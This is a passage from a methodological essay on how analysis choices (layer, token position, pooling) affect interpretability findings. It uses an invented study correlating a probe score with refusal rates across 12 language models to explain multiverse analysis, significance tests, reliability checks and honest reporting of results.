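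Which side has the better case depends on how strong the team's claim is. A test of a claim about the last prompt token should exclude recipes that use response tokens, but if the claim names no recipe, a critic may fairly include every one its wording allows. Rohrer and colleagues accept this use as long as researchers might plausibly have tried the included analyses.

Argument and experiment can also settle some disagreements about options. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the method of altering prompts could lead to very different conclusions about which components matter, and they gave reasons for preferring some metrics and methods over others. A team can drop an option from the grid because it has a known defect, provided that they don't first check whether dropping it improves the result.

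### Options that one team would not think of

A multiverse analysis can only combine the options its team has listed. Many-analyst studies avoid this limit by giving the same data and question to independent researchers. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports a project in which 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses of 100 published claims, with at least five for each claim.

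Only 34% of the reanalyses produced an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% came within 0.20. The conclusions agreed more often, with 74% matching the original, 24% being inconclusive or showing no effect, and 2% showing the opposite effect. All the analysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 cases. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher did not agree with the original results more often, so a lack of skill doesn't obviously explain the differences.

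A many-analyst study shows which analyses researchers actually choose, whereas a grid gives an unusual combination of choices the same weight as a common one. But as in a grid, the analyses may answer different questions. Rohrer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of an earlier many-analyst project in which most of the variation disappeared when only analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity were included.

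The invented team could send its activations and refusal scores to five other groups and ask each for one correlation. The groups might suggest a formula or pooling rule that the original 96 recipes left out. Five groups could still miss a common choice. If one researcher in five would use a certain recipe, there is about a 33% chance that none of the five groups would use it. Aczel and colleagues note that their analysts had seen the original papers, which may have drawn some of them towards the published method. To avoid this, the invented team would have to withhold its own recipe until the other groups had submitted their results.

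## Why a result can hold under one recipe and fail under another

In the invented example, the correlation is 0.78 at the last prompt token (p = 0.003) and 0.35 for the response average (p = 0.26). Only the first is significant, but the separate p-values do not test the difference between the two correlations. The team would need to test that difference before concluding that its predictor works in one place and fails in the other.

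### Testing the difference between the two correlations

*The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) points out that even a large gap between two p-values can reflect a small and uncertain difference between the estimates. In an example from Gelman's *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), two identical experiments give p = 0.2 and p = 0.005, so their estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error √2 times that of either estimate, so these results are only 1.53/√2 = 1.1 standard errors apart.

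The two invented correlations are not independent, because they share the same 12 models and the same refusal scores. A test for this situation also needs the correlation between the two predictors, r₁₂ = 0.50. Williams published one in 1959, which García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, sets out along with nine alternatives:

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √{(n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) / [2D + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³(n − 3)/(n − 1)]}

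Here r̄ is the average of r₁ and r₂, and D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. For the invented numbers:

D = 1 − 0.608 − 0.123 − 0.250 + 0.273 = 0.292

t = 0.43 × √[13.5/(0.584 + 0.033)] = 2.01

With n − 3 = 9 degrees of freedom, this gives p ≈ 0.08. Steiger's test, from 1980, compares the Fisher-transformed correlations and allows for the correlation c between their sampling errors, which is about 0.35 here:

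z = (z₁ − z₂)√(n − 3)/√(2 − 2c) = 0.680 × 3/1.139 = 1.79

This gives p ≈ 0.07. So the team can't reject the hypothesis that the two recipes predict refusal equally well.

*cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) is free software that runs all ten tests. Nine of them return a p-value, and all nine p-values for the invented numbers are between about 0.07 and 0.08. The team should still name its test before running it. García‐Pérez found that five of the ten had unacceptable error rates even with normally distributed data, and that none of the other five had acceptable error rates with every kind of non-normal data he tried. His smallest simulated sample was 20, so the tests' accuracy with 12 models is less certain.

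A non-significant difference does not show that the recipes are equally good. One of the ten methods gives a 95% interval for the difference of −0.03 to 1.02, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a very large one. If the true correlations were exactly 0.78, 0.35 and 0.50, the team would need about 25 independent models for an 80% chance of a significant result. If resemblance within families reduces the panel to about 6 effective models, as in the earlier calculation, the evidence for a difference is even weaker, and Steiger's test gives p ≈ 0.30.

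Most of the drop in correlation from 0.78 to 0.35 follows from the weak agreement between the two versions of the predictor, which correlate at only 0.50. If the response average were related to refusal only through what it shares with the reading at the last prompt token, its expected correlation with refusal would be 0.50 × 0.78 = 0.39, close to the observed 0.35. Adding the response average to a regression on the last-token reading raises the explained variance in refusal only from 60.8% to 61.1%. The team therefore needs to find out why the two versions agree so weakly.

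### Six explanations and what they predict

The team can't settle this with the original three coefficients, but the possible explanations predict different results in further tests.

| Explanation | Expected in a large set of new models | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The two correlations are about equal | Apply both recipes, unchanged, to new models |
| Selection of the better recipe | The higher correlation falls and the lower one barely changes | Choose the recipe on separate data |
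| A noisier measure | The gap remains, but shrinks with more prompts | Compare halves of the probe set |
| A different quantity | The gap remains with any number of prompts | Correct the agreement between the predictors for noise |
| Response length | The gap changes when every model is read over the same number of tokens | Average a fixed number of response tokens |
| A signal present only at that place | The gap remains, and neighbouring layers agree | Intervene there and elsewhere |

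Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a result can hold under one recipe partly by luck, because researchers tried several, and partly because that recipe measures more precisely than its rival.

If the two true correlations were equal, a gap at least as large as the one in the invented example would appear by chance in about 1 panel in 13, and either recipe could do better in the next panel. If selection contributed to the gap, the correlation under the team's recipe would tend to drop more in the next panel, because the team searched for that recipe while its colleague tried the other without searching.

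The search alone could account for nearly the whole gap. Suppose all 96 recipes had a true correlation of 0.35 with refusal, and any two of them correlated at 0.50 with each other. The best of the 96 would typically show a correlation of about 0.75, while a recipe chosen without searching would average about 0.35. Williams's test does not correct for this search, so its p-value of 0.08 is too low if the team found its recipe by searching.

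### A noisier measure

A noisier predictor correlates less strongly with refusal, by the formula used earlier for brain imaging, which is known as Spearman's attenuation formula:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of predictor × reliability of outcome)

Suppose both recipes measure the same quantity, and one is simply noisier. The true correlation and the reliability of the outcome are then the same for both and cancel out when one observed correlation is divided by the other:

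reliability₂ = reliability₁ × (r₂/r₁)²

If the first predictor has a reliability of 0.9, the second would need a reliability of 0.9 × (0.35/0.78)² = 0.18, which means 82% of the variance between models in the response average would have to be noise. If the refusal scores also have a reliability of 0.9, the true correlation is 0.78/0.9 = 0.87 under both recipes.

The response average probably has some extra noise because it varies with the responses each model happens to generate, as well as with the choice of prompts. The reading at the last prompt token varies mainly with the choice of prompts, since a fixed prompt gives the same activations every time, apart from small numerical differences. Even with this extra noise, a reliability of 0.18 would be extremely low for an average over many prompts.

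The team can estimate the reliability from data it already has:

1. Split the probe set at random into two halves, keeping matched pairs and variants of a template together.
2. In each of the 12 models, refit the probe and compute the response-average predictor separately in each half.
3. Correlate the 12 values from one half with the 12 values from the other.
4. Repeat this for several hundred random splits and average the correlations. If the average is h, the reliability of the full probe set is 2h/(1 + h).

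The last step, the Spearman–Brown formula, is needed because each half is noisier than the full set, having only half as many prompts. The halves should correlate at only about 0.10 if the reliability of the response average is 0.18, and at about 0.82 if it is 0.9.

Even 12 models can help distinguish those two results, though not conclusively. A correlation of 0.82 between halves would have a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.95, and a correlation of 0.10 would have one from −0.50 to 0.64. Repeating the split removes the effect of any particular division but doesn't narrow these intervals, because the 12 models stay the same. The halves can also agree because they share a flaw. If one person wrote all the requests in an unusual style, the measured reliability will be higher than the probe set's agreement with one written by someone else.

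Another check is to add prompts. Using four times as many would raise a reliability of 0.18 to 0.47 and the expected correlation with refusal from 0.35 to 0.56. If the correlation stays near 0.35, noise from the choice of prompts is probably not the main cause, though an increase from 0.35 to 0.56 is hard to detect with 12 models.

The attenuation formula assumes that errors in the predictor are unrelated to errors in the outcome. This assumption can fail if the team computes both on the same prompts, which is another reason to use separate prompts for each.

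The observed correlation of 0.50 between the two predictors does not rule out noise. If they measured the same quantity with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.18, they should correlate at √(0.9 × 0.18) = 0.40, well within sampling error of 0.50.

### A different quantity

Suppose the split halves show that the response average has a reliability of 0.85 (another invented number). Noise would then lower its expected correlation with refusal only from 0.78 to 0.76. The team can also estimate how well the two predictors would agree if both were free of noise:

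0.50/√(0.9 × 0.85) = 0.57

If the two recipes measured the same quantity, the corrected agreement between them would be close to 1. The value of 0.57 suggests that they rank the models differently for a reason that more prompts would not remove. But the interval around the uncorrected value of 0.50 runs from −0.10 to 0.83, so the corrected agreement could be as high as 0.95.

The two recipes could easily measure different things, since the response average may reflect the wording and topic of the model's own answer. The team can test this by giving all 12 models the same response texts and recomputing the average. If the two predictors then agree much better, differences between the models' own responses probably caused the earlier disagreement.

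A study may measure a different quantity from the one in its claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this mismatch from three other problems: estimation error, which includes random variation and failure to correct for multiple tests; misspecification, where even the best available explanation fits poorly; and non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. More data can reduce random error, but a measure of response text still won't measure a decision made before the response.

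In the invented example, if the team calls both numbers "the refusal direction", its claim covers two quantities, and evidence for one will look like evidence for the other. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious version of this problem in *Position*, which applies causal inference to interpretability. A concept may occupy several dimensions of the activations, so probes trained on different data can find different directions, each capturing part of the same representation.

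This would be a reason to combine the recipes instead of choosing one. In the invented panel, however, the response average adds only 0.3 percentage points to the explained variance. There is no sign that it captures a missing part of whatever predicts refusal, although 12 models are too few to rule out a modest contribution.

### Response length and other confounders

A response average depends on how much each model writes. Suppose two models both score 2 on each of the first 20 response tokens and 0 afterwards. If one writes 50 tokens and the other 400, their averages are 0.8 and 0.1. The predictor would then largely measure how briefly each model answers.

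Response length can hide a real correlation or create a false one. Suppose that in the invented panel, length correlates at −0.7 with the response average. If length is uncorrelated with refusal, controlling for it raises the correlation between the response average and refusal from 0.35 to 0.49, because differences in length were obscuring part of the signal. If length correlates at −0.4 with refusal, the same control lowers the correlation from 0.35 to 0.11, so differences in length may have produced most of it.

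The second result has another possible explanation. Refusals are often short, so a model may write less because it refuses more. Length is then a consequence of the outcome, and controlling for it can remove a real relationship.

A better test is to average the same number of response tokens in every model, for example the first 20. If differences in response length were hiding the signal, the correlation should rise. But those 20 tokens often contain the refusal itself, so a high correlation could show only that the activations reflect the words the model is writing. To check this, the team could compare the models' activations on the same opening words.

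Confounders can also raise the correlation when the predictor is measured at the last prompt token. In a chat format, that token is usually part of a marker that differs between developers. If the markers affect the predictor and developers also differ in how strictly they train models to refuse, the predictor may partly reflect which developer made the model. Measuring at the last token of the request itself in every model would help to test this, as would the control for model family described earlier.

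### What an intervention adds

If the correlation at the last prompt token holds in new models, both predictors are reliable, and the obvious confounders have been ruled out, the signal may exist only at that token. The team can look for causal evidence by changing the activations there and measuring refusal.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show which claims different kinds of evidence can support. They follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in separating three levels:

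- An association shows that activations predict refusal. It supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer could encode another concept that affects both the activations and refusal.
- An intervention shows that changing the activations changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the team has found *the* mechanism, since other parts of the network may have the same effect, or that the result extends to new kinds of prompt.
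- A counterfactual concerns one particular case, such as whether a model that complied with a harmful request would have refused if one activation had been different. This also requires assumptions about what else would have stayed the same.

The invented correlation shows only an association, whichever recipe the team uses. To test whether a signal at the last prompt token affects refusal, the team could add the probe's direction there and compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same length. It should also add the same amount of the probe's direction at other tokens and layers. If refusal rises only when the team adds the probe's direction at the last prompt token, that is good evidence that the location matters. A failure is harder to interpret, because the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that best changes behaviour, as Sadeghi and Becker found.

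A successful intervention within one model doesn't explain why some models refuse more than others, but the size of its effect can help explain it. If refusal rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, as in an earlier invented example, a correlation of 0.78 means that models one standard deviation higher on the predictor refuse about 16 points more often. If the correlation is entirely causal, raising a model's predictor by that amount should raise its refusal rate by roughly 16 points. A rise of 2 points would suggest that other differences between the models account for most of the correlation. This comparison is approximate because an added direction can have side effects and refusal rates can't go above 100%.

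Joshi and colleagues examined 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supports. Most commonly, papers used an intervention to claim that a component "encodes" something or is "the" circuit. Treating some of these phrases as convention lowers the figure to 47%. Language models did most of the rating and agreed only moderately with one another, so the exact share is uncertain. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording and that the underlying findings may be sound.

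Some uses of a predictor don't require causal evidence. Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and others the pragmatic view that researchers should judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues respond that this success carries over to new conditions only if the test has ruled out explanations for it that would not hold there.

The right view for the invented team depends on its goal. To forecast refusal in similar models, the team only needs a correlation that holds in new models, even if the predictor merely tracks something else. It needs to know why the correlation holds if it wants to change refusal or rely on the predictor in very different models.

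### When the best-fitting recipe is the wrong one

If the correlation is strong at the last prompt token, the team may also conclude that the relevant information lies there. That conclusion assumes that the recipe that predicts best is the right one.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested a similar assumption in research that compares neural networks with human perception. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments of which of three pictured objects was the odd one out, learning a linear transformation of each model's activations. They then used one fitted model at a time to generate artificial judgments that were as variable as the human ones, and refitted all 20 models to those data. Because they knew which model had generated each dataset, they could check how often that model predicted the data best.

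Even with 4.2 million training judgments, the model that generated the data ranked first less than 80% of the time. With thousands of judgments, it ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The errors were systematic, with one model repeatedly ranking first on data that others had generated. More flexible transformations improved the predictions but made the correct model harder to identify, because the fitting removed differences between the models.

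These percentages apply to one task and one set of models. The invented team also fits its probe to labelled requests rather than refusal rates, so it has less freedom to make every recipe match the outcome. But it has 96 recipes and only 12 data points, and many of the recipes give similar predictors.

Suppose the right recipe has a true correlation of 0.78 with refusal. Another recipe correlates with it at 0.90 and is related to refusal only through that correlation, so its own true correlation with refusal is 0.70. In a panel of 12 independent models, the wrong recipe would show the higher correlation with refusal about one time in five. The right recipe would be much harder to identify in a grid with many such alternatives.

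The team can run a version of Avitan and Golan's check on its own grid. It would add noise to one recipe's predictor to create artificial refusal scores that correlate with it at a plausible level, then search all 96 recipes for the best match. Repeating this for every recipe would show how often the search finds the recipe that produced the scores, or at least the right token rule and block of layers. If the search usually picks the right token rule but the wrong layer, the real data can support a claim about the token but not about the layer.

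The true source of the behaviour may also be missing from the grid. Avitan and Golan note that this is normal with real data, so a method that succeeds in their simulations can still fail in practice.

### When dependence on the recipe supports a theory

A theory can predict that a result will depend on the recipe. If models decide before they start writing whether to refuse, a measure of that decision should work at the end of the prompt and may work less well later. The drop to 0.35 could then support the theory, provided the team predicted it.

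Suppose the team had written down a prediction that the highest correlation would occur at the last prompt token in layers 9 to 16. That region contains 8 of the 96 recipes, so if every recipe were equally likely to give the highest correlation, the prediction would be correct 1 time in 12. A correct prediction is therefore some evidence for the theory, though less if earlier studies had already made that region an obvious guess. The evidence would be stronger if the team had also predicted where the correlation should be weak.

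Nearby layers should give similar results. The correlations between three variables limit one another, and García‐Pérez gives the possible range. If the predictors at layers 12 and 13 agree at 0.95 and layer 12 correlates with refusal at 0.78, the correlation at layer 13 must be

0.95 × 0.78 ± √[(1 − 0.95²)(1 − 0.78²)] = 0.74 ± 0.20

The correlation at layer 13 must therefore lie between 0.55 and 0.94. A correlation of 0.20 there would require the two predictors to correlate with each other at 0.77 or less, which would be surprisingly low for neighbouring layers. The team should check how reliable its measurements are and look for a coding error before proposing a theory about layer 12.

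Agreement between nearby layers makes an isolated error less likely, but it is only weak evidence against chance. If layer 12 has a high correlation because of which 12 models the team happened to study, layer 13's correlation will be high largely for the same reason. Testing for chance requires new models, and interventions can show whether the same layers affect behaviour.

An isolated peak that is explained only afterwards counts against a theory, particularly if interventions there have no more effect than elsewhere. It is too easy to find an explanation that fits the peak. If the response average had given 0.78 and the last prompt token 0.35, the team could have said that models commit to refusing only as they write, and a result doesn't support a theory that could also have explained the opposite result.

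## How to report a result that depends on the recipe

The invented team has a correlation of 0.78 under one recipe and 0.35 under another. Its paper has to report both and state which results came from analyses the team planned and which the team found by searching.

### Writing up the result in order

1. State the claim and the unit of analysis. The invented claim is that a probe score correlates with refusal rate across 12 models from 4 families.
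2. Name the primary recipe, which is the one behind the main claim, and say when the team chose it. Give the layer, token position, pooling rule, probe set and formula.
3. List every recipe the team tried, including those that crashed and those it dropped early.
4. Give the primary estimate with its interval and a p-value corrected for the search.
5. Show the result for every recipe in the grid.
6. State where the claim fails, naming the recipes, models or prompts.

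"Planned" and "unplanned" are often too crude to describe when a team made a choice. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of intermediate values in maths problems, gives every analysis a status. "Pre-registered" means that the researchers froze the thresholds in a saved version of their files before the run. "Pilot" means that the run helped them choose the design, and "rule before running" means that they added the analysis later but wrote down how to read the result before seeing it. The list includes disappointing outcomes, such as a pre-registered gain of 6.4 points that fell short of its 8.25-point threshold and is marked "unclear". Under these labels, the invented team's choice of layer 12 would be post hoc, even if it had planned the search.

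*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) adds the outcomes to its pre-registered rules without editing the rules, and lists deviations from the plan separately. One deviation was discarding the first version of a dataset before scoring it. Mahale also drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each possible direction of the result. The invented team could draft two abstracts before testing new models, which would make it harder to present a failure as a success.

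The earlier interval of 0.37 to 0.94 is too narrow for a recipe that won a search. The team can widen it with the shuffles from the max-statistic permutation test. Suppose the grid behaves like 15 independent recipes, so the corrected p-value is 0.04 and the largest correlation stays below about 0.77 in 95% of shuffles. On Fisher's z scale, 0.77 is 1.02. Using this as the margin instead of 1.96 × 0.333 = 0.65 gives

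z = 1.045 ± 1.02 = 0.025 and 2.065

The interval for the correlation then runs from 0.02 to 0.97. The same margin applies to all 96 recipes at once, so it covers whichever one the team picks. The margin is approximate because it assumes the errors behave the same way whether or not the correlations are real.

It also treats the models as independent. Suppose shuffling whole families as blocks gives a corrected p-value of 0.29, roughly what you'd expect if models in the same family correlated at 0.5 on both measures. The team has to report this value too, because it leaves little evidence for the correlation.

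A figure with 4 rows for the token rules and 24 columns for the layers can show the full grid. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) recommend a similar approach for brain images. They outline the significant results and show the others too, with weaker results fainter. Most published images hide the nonsignificant results. In one example, the usual image showed a single active region on the right side of the brain, while the full image also showed a weaker response on the left. If only one recipe in the invented example passes the threshold of 0.77, a figure that hid the rest would suggest a signal confined to layer 12. The full figure would show an average correlation of 0.60 across layers 9 to 16.

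The team chose the edges of that band after seeing the results, so it should check whether moving the edges changes the description. Mahale did this for the categories of circuit size. Halving all the size thresholds changed the disagreement rate only slightly, from 73.2% to 74.5%, and doubling them changed it to 72.3%.

A paper that states where its claim fails should also address other people's results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, asks authors to explain differences from earlier reports and to document disputes over interpretation. The invented paper should therefore mention the colleague's result of 0.35 and say what might explain it.

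### What goes in the abstract, the main text and the files

The abstract should give the number of models and families, the primary recipe, the number of recipes tried, the corrected p-value and the most damaging counterexample, because many readers will read nothing else. The main text needs the figure of the full grid, the status of each analysis, the test of the difference between the two recipes and the check on model families. The appendix can hold all 96 coefficients with the number of models behind each, the leave-one-out results, and the options the team excluded and why.

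Uploading the full results is not a substitute for showing them in the paper. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a widely cited brain imaging project that left a strong impression of poor reproducibility. Other researchers reanalysed its public data and found much better agreement, but their paper came out three years later and had far less impact.

A file with 12 refusal rates and 12 × 96 = 1,152 predictor values is enough to repeat every correlation and shuffle. To check how the team measured the predictor, others also need:

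- the exact model versions, tokenizers and numerical precision
- the prompts after chat formatting, the generated responses and the sampling settings
- the position and identity of every token read
- the code, with a note on whether "layer 0" means the embeddings
- the probe direction for each model and recipe, and the random seeds

Li and colleagues recommend logging the exact token beside every score. In the invented panel, such a log could show that the "last prompt token" is a line break in one model and part of a chat marker in another.

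The team could also save the pooled activations for each prompt. With 1,000 prompts, 96 recipes and vectors of 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each, this takes about 0.8 gigabytes per model, or 9.4 gigabytes for the panel. Others could then try a new formula or normalisation without running the models, but they would have to extract the activations again to try a new token rule.

Saved activations also help when someone finds a bug. Before correcting the code for the deception-probe experiment, the researcher reran the old version and reproduced the saved activations exactly, which let them isolate the effect of the correction. But some records of the original run were missing, and the researcher could not verify every detail.

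### Wording that the evidence permits

The table pairs each of six patterns with wording it would justify. All the numbers are invented and refer to a panel of 12 models.

| Pattern across recipes | Example | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| Stable everywhere | 0.65 to 0.80 under all 96 recipes | "The predictor correlated with refusal in these models under every recipe we tried." |
| Same sign, varying size | 0.15 to 0.78 | "The correlation was positive under every recipe, but its size depended on the recipe." |
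| Present in a band of neighbouring layers | About 0.60 in layers 9–16, 0.10 in layers 1–8 | "At the last prompt token, the correlation was highest in layers 9 to 16." |
| Present under one recipe only | 0.78 at layer 12, below 0.30 at layers 11 and 13 | "One of 96 recipes gave a high correlation. Neighbouring layers did not, so this may be chance or an error." |
| Reversed in sign | 0.70 at the prompt, −0.65 in the response | "The direction of the correlation depended on which tokens we read." |
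| Too imprecise to tell | 0.45 and 0.20, with intervals of −0.17 to 0.81 and −0.42 to 0.69 | "We cannot tell whether the predictor is related to refusal, or whether the recipe matters." |

With 12 models, imprecision is the first thing to check. Correlations of 0.30 and −0.20 have opposite signs, but both are within sampling error of zero, so they don't establish a reversal. Even a result that is stable across measurement choices is weak evidence about other models.

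The wording in two rows applies to the invented result. In this panel, the correlations at the last prompt token appear across a band of layers, but the comparison between 0.78 and 0.35 is too imprecise to show whether the two recipes differ.

The choice of verb also matters. Joshi and colleagues list "correlates with", "predicts" and "is decodable from" as suitable for associations. "Mediates" and "causally affects" need an intervention, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" make even stronger claims. In their scheme, "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". Their checklist for authors is less strict and gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, so "encodes" is best avoided. "Predicts" can also mislead, because readers may assume the team tested the predictor on new models.

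Joshi and colleagues found strong wording about as often in abstracts (53.3% of claims) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain it. But the seven language models that rated the claims under identical instructions flagged between 34% and 66% of them, so a list of verbs cannot replace judgment.

### An overclaim and its correction

*RIGOURATE* (2026) defines overclaiming as wording that makes a claim stronger than the paper's own evidence supports. By this definition, a sentence can overclaim even if every number in it is correct, as in this abstract for the invented study:

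> We show that the refusal direction consistently predicts refusal in language models, explaining 61% of the variance (r = 0.78, p = 0.003), and that it encodes the decision to refuse.

A corrected version would be:

> In an exploratory search of 96 recipes across 12 models from 4 families, a probe score correlated most strongly with refusal rate when we took the score at the last prompt token of layer 12 (r = 0.78). After correcting for the search, p was 0.04, or 0.29 when we kept models from the same family together. Averaging over the response at the same layer gave r = 0.35.

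The changes are as follows:

- "We show" becomes "in an exploratory search", because the team chose the recipe after seeing the refusal rates.
- "The refusal direction" becomes "a probe score" with a layer and token, because the original wording implied that any reasonable recipe would work.
- "Consistently" goes, because another recipe at the same layer gave 0.35. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), which uses a language model to check papers' claims against their results, lists this word among its examples of overstatement.
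- "Language models" becomes "12 models from 4 families", the only models the team tested.
- "Predicts" becomes "correlated", because the team made no forecasts for new models.
- The p-value of 0.003 would be right only for a recipe fixed in advance and for independent models.
- The 61% goes, because the search inflates the correlation and squaring it makes the exaggeration worse. If the true correlation were 0.50, the predictor would explain 25% of the variance.
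- "Encodes the decision to refuse" goes, because the team ran no interventions.

The results section can overclaim in other ways:

> The refusal direction strongly predicted refusal (r = 0.78, p = 0.003). The effect was specific to the last prompt token, since the response average was not significant (r = 0.35, p = 0.26). This shows that models decide whether to refuse before they start writing. Results were robust to the choice of layer.

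Corrected, it would read:

> We computed the predictor under 96 recipes (24 layers and 4 token rules) and selected the one with the highest correlation. That recipe, the last prompt token at layer 12, gave r = 0.78 in 12 models (95% interval 0.02 to 0.97, allowing for the search but not for model families). The search-corrected p-value was 0.04 when we shuffled models freely and 0.29 when we kept families together. At the last prompt token, correlations averaged 0.10 in layers 1–8, 0.60 in layers 9–16 and 0.50 in layers 17–24. The average correlation over all 96 recipes was 0.25. The response average at layer 12 gave r = 0.35, which did not differ significantly from 0.78 (p = 0.08, ignoring the search). We have not tested the recipe on new models.

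In the first version, the only evidence of a difference is that one result is significant and the other is not. The second version reports a direct test of the difference. It also replaces "robust to the choice of layer" with averages that contradict that claim, since the correlation nearly disappears in the first eight layers. The sentence about when models decide could move to the discussion as a hypothesis, along with the intervention that would test it.

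### The workflow in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a broader workflow for interpretability claims. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that should answer questions about a network, and asks researchers to:

1. specify the behaviour and inputs, the questions to answer, the kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error
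2. report the residual risk, which is the error that remains under the best explanation allowed
3. determine whether the evidence supports one explanation or several
4. report uncertainty, including variation across seeds, datasets and analysis choices
5. compare the result with computational nulls, such as randomised networks
6. state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open

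The workflow is meant for explanations of a single network, but most of it also applies to a correlation across models. In the invented study, each of the 96 recipes gives a straight line that predicts the refusal rate from the predictor, and these lines are the allowed explanations. The best one leaves 39% of the variance unexplained. The true residual risk is probably higher, because the team chose the recipe and fitted the line on the same 12 models.

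The paper illustrates the problem of multiple explanations with a tiny network. Its input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B, so a researcher who has only compared outputs should report that either one is sufficient. But if the researcher intervenes by setting A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit with only B still predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes passes all such tests. By the same reasoning, if layers 11, 12 and 13 fit the refusal rates about equally well, the invented team should name all three.

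The paper recommends that researchers report nulls, uncertainty and scope, but they need not use its formal notation. They can restrict the kinds of explanation they consider if they state this restriction as an assumption. The paper also argues, correctly, that the workflow takes little compute, because bootstrapping reuses saved activations and several nulls need at most one run of the model. However, controls that take little compute can be uninformative. For example, rotating the activations, which the paper recommends, tests nothing for most linear probes, as shown earlier.

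Exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses is exempt, which is reasonable because a team still looking for a promising layer cannot specify everything in advance. But the exemption is easy to misuse. The search in the invented example qualifies if the paper offers layer 12 as a hypothesis to test on new models, but not if the abstract claims that the predictor works. Even an exploratory paper should report how many recipes it tried, because anyone planning a follow-up needs to know how far the correlation of 0.78 is likely to fall.

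### One planned analysis or the whole grid

Some researchers would prefer the team to report a single analysis specified in advance. This has the advantages of a frozen protocol, including a lower threshold for significance. If the models are independent, the correlation would have to reach 0.58, instead of about 0.77 for the invented search. Auspurg's objection to unjustified regressions also supports a narrower analysis.

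The reason to report the whole grid is that readers cannot tell from a single analysis whether the result would survive other defensible choices, as *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* points out. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, add that a single analysis involves hidden multiple testing, because researchers rarely correct for the tests they could have run had they chosen differently. A frozen protocol avoids this problem, which arises only if the data could have influenced the choice. But a frozen recipe can still be a poor one. If the team had committed to the response average, it would have reported a well-documented correlation of 0.35 and missed the higher one at the prompt.

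Critics object that large grids can hide an effect that appears in only a few recipes. *The Comet Toolbox*, a paper on software for multiverse analysis in brain imaging, warns that poorly justified options can obscure plausible effects. If a predictor correlates with refusal at 0.60 in 8 of the 96 recipes and at zero in the other 88, the average over the grid is 0.05. A reader who saw only that average would conclude that the predictor doesn't work.

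Defenders of the grid can reply that the average hides the effect but the grid does not. If the eight recipes are neighbouring layers at one token position, they will stand out as a block in the figure. The max-statistic test is also less vulnerable than an average, because it uses only the highest correlation. However, the 88 other recipes still raise its threshold. If the team had planned to test only those eight recipes, and the eight behaved like two independent ones, the threshold would fall from about 0.77 to 0.64. The objection therefore has some force when a team tests the whole grid, but much less when it only shows it.

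A team can test one recipe and still report the results of all the others. If the invented team had fixed layer 12 and the last prompt token in advance, its p-value would be 0.003 whatever else the figure showed, assuming independent models. That p-value would no longer apply if the team moved its main claim to a higher correlation elsewhere in the grid. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend treating a multiverse as deliberately exploratory when researchers are unsure whether the options are equivalent, and that uncertainty probably applies to the four token rules.

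A report can show 96 results without discussing all of them. When brain imaging researchers worried about having to discuss every result, Taylor and colleagues answered that authors can discuss the results of particular interest and leave the rest as context.

### Reporting a replication

A team that repeats the study should run the original recipe before trying alternatives. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar order for audits, in which auditors collect the exact model version, code, prompts and seeds, reproduce some of the original results, and then vary the metrics, prompts and seeds.

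Their hypothetical example shows why auditors need both stages. Researchers claim to have found the components a model uses to flag possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main plots, with similar effect sizes. But the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the model's score for "urgent" with its score for a non-urgent label, several supposedly important components have almost no effect. Reproduction alone would have confirmed a flawed measure. Because the auditors had reproduced the result first, they could attribute the change to the metric.

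Suppose a second team applies the invented recipe to 12 new models and finds r = 0.30, then searches the other 95 recipes and finds r = 0.70 at layer 15. "The result failed to replicate" would be too strong. The two panels' estimates for the original recipe differ by

(1.045 − 0.310)/(0.333 × √2) = 1.56 standard errors

This gives p ≈ 0.12, even before allowing for the inflation of the original 0.78. "The result replicated at a different layer" would be wrong as well, because the 0.70 comes from a new search. The second team could write:

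> The original recipe gave r = 0.30 in 12 new models (95% interval −0.33 to 0.75), which neither confirms nor rules out the original claim. The highest correlation among the other 95 recipes, 0.70 at layer 15, is a new exploratory result.

If the original paper omits a detail, such as the chat format, the second team should report what it used. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the team tested the same recipe.

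### Keeping track of conflicting results

Better habits in individual papers may not be enough. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) argues that field-wide practices in benchmark ranking are unlikely to change one paper at a time.

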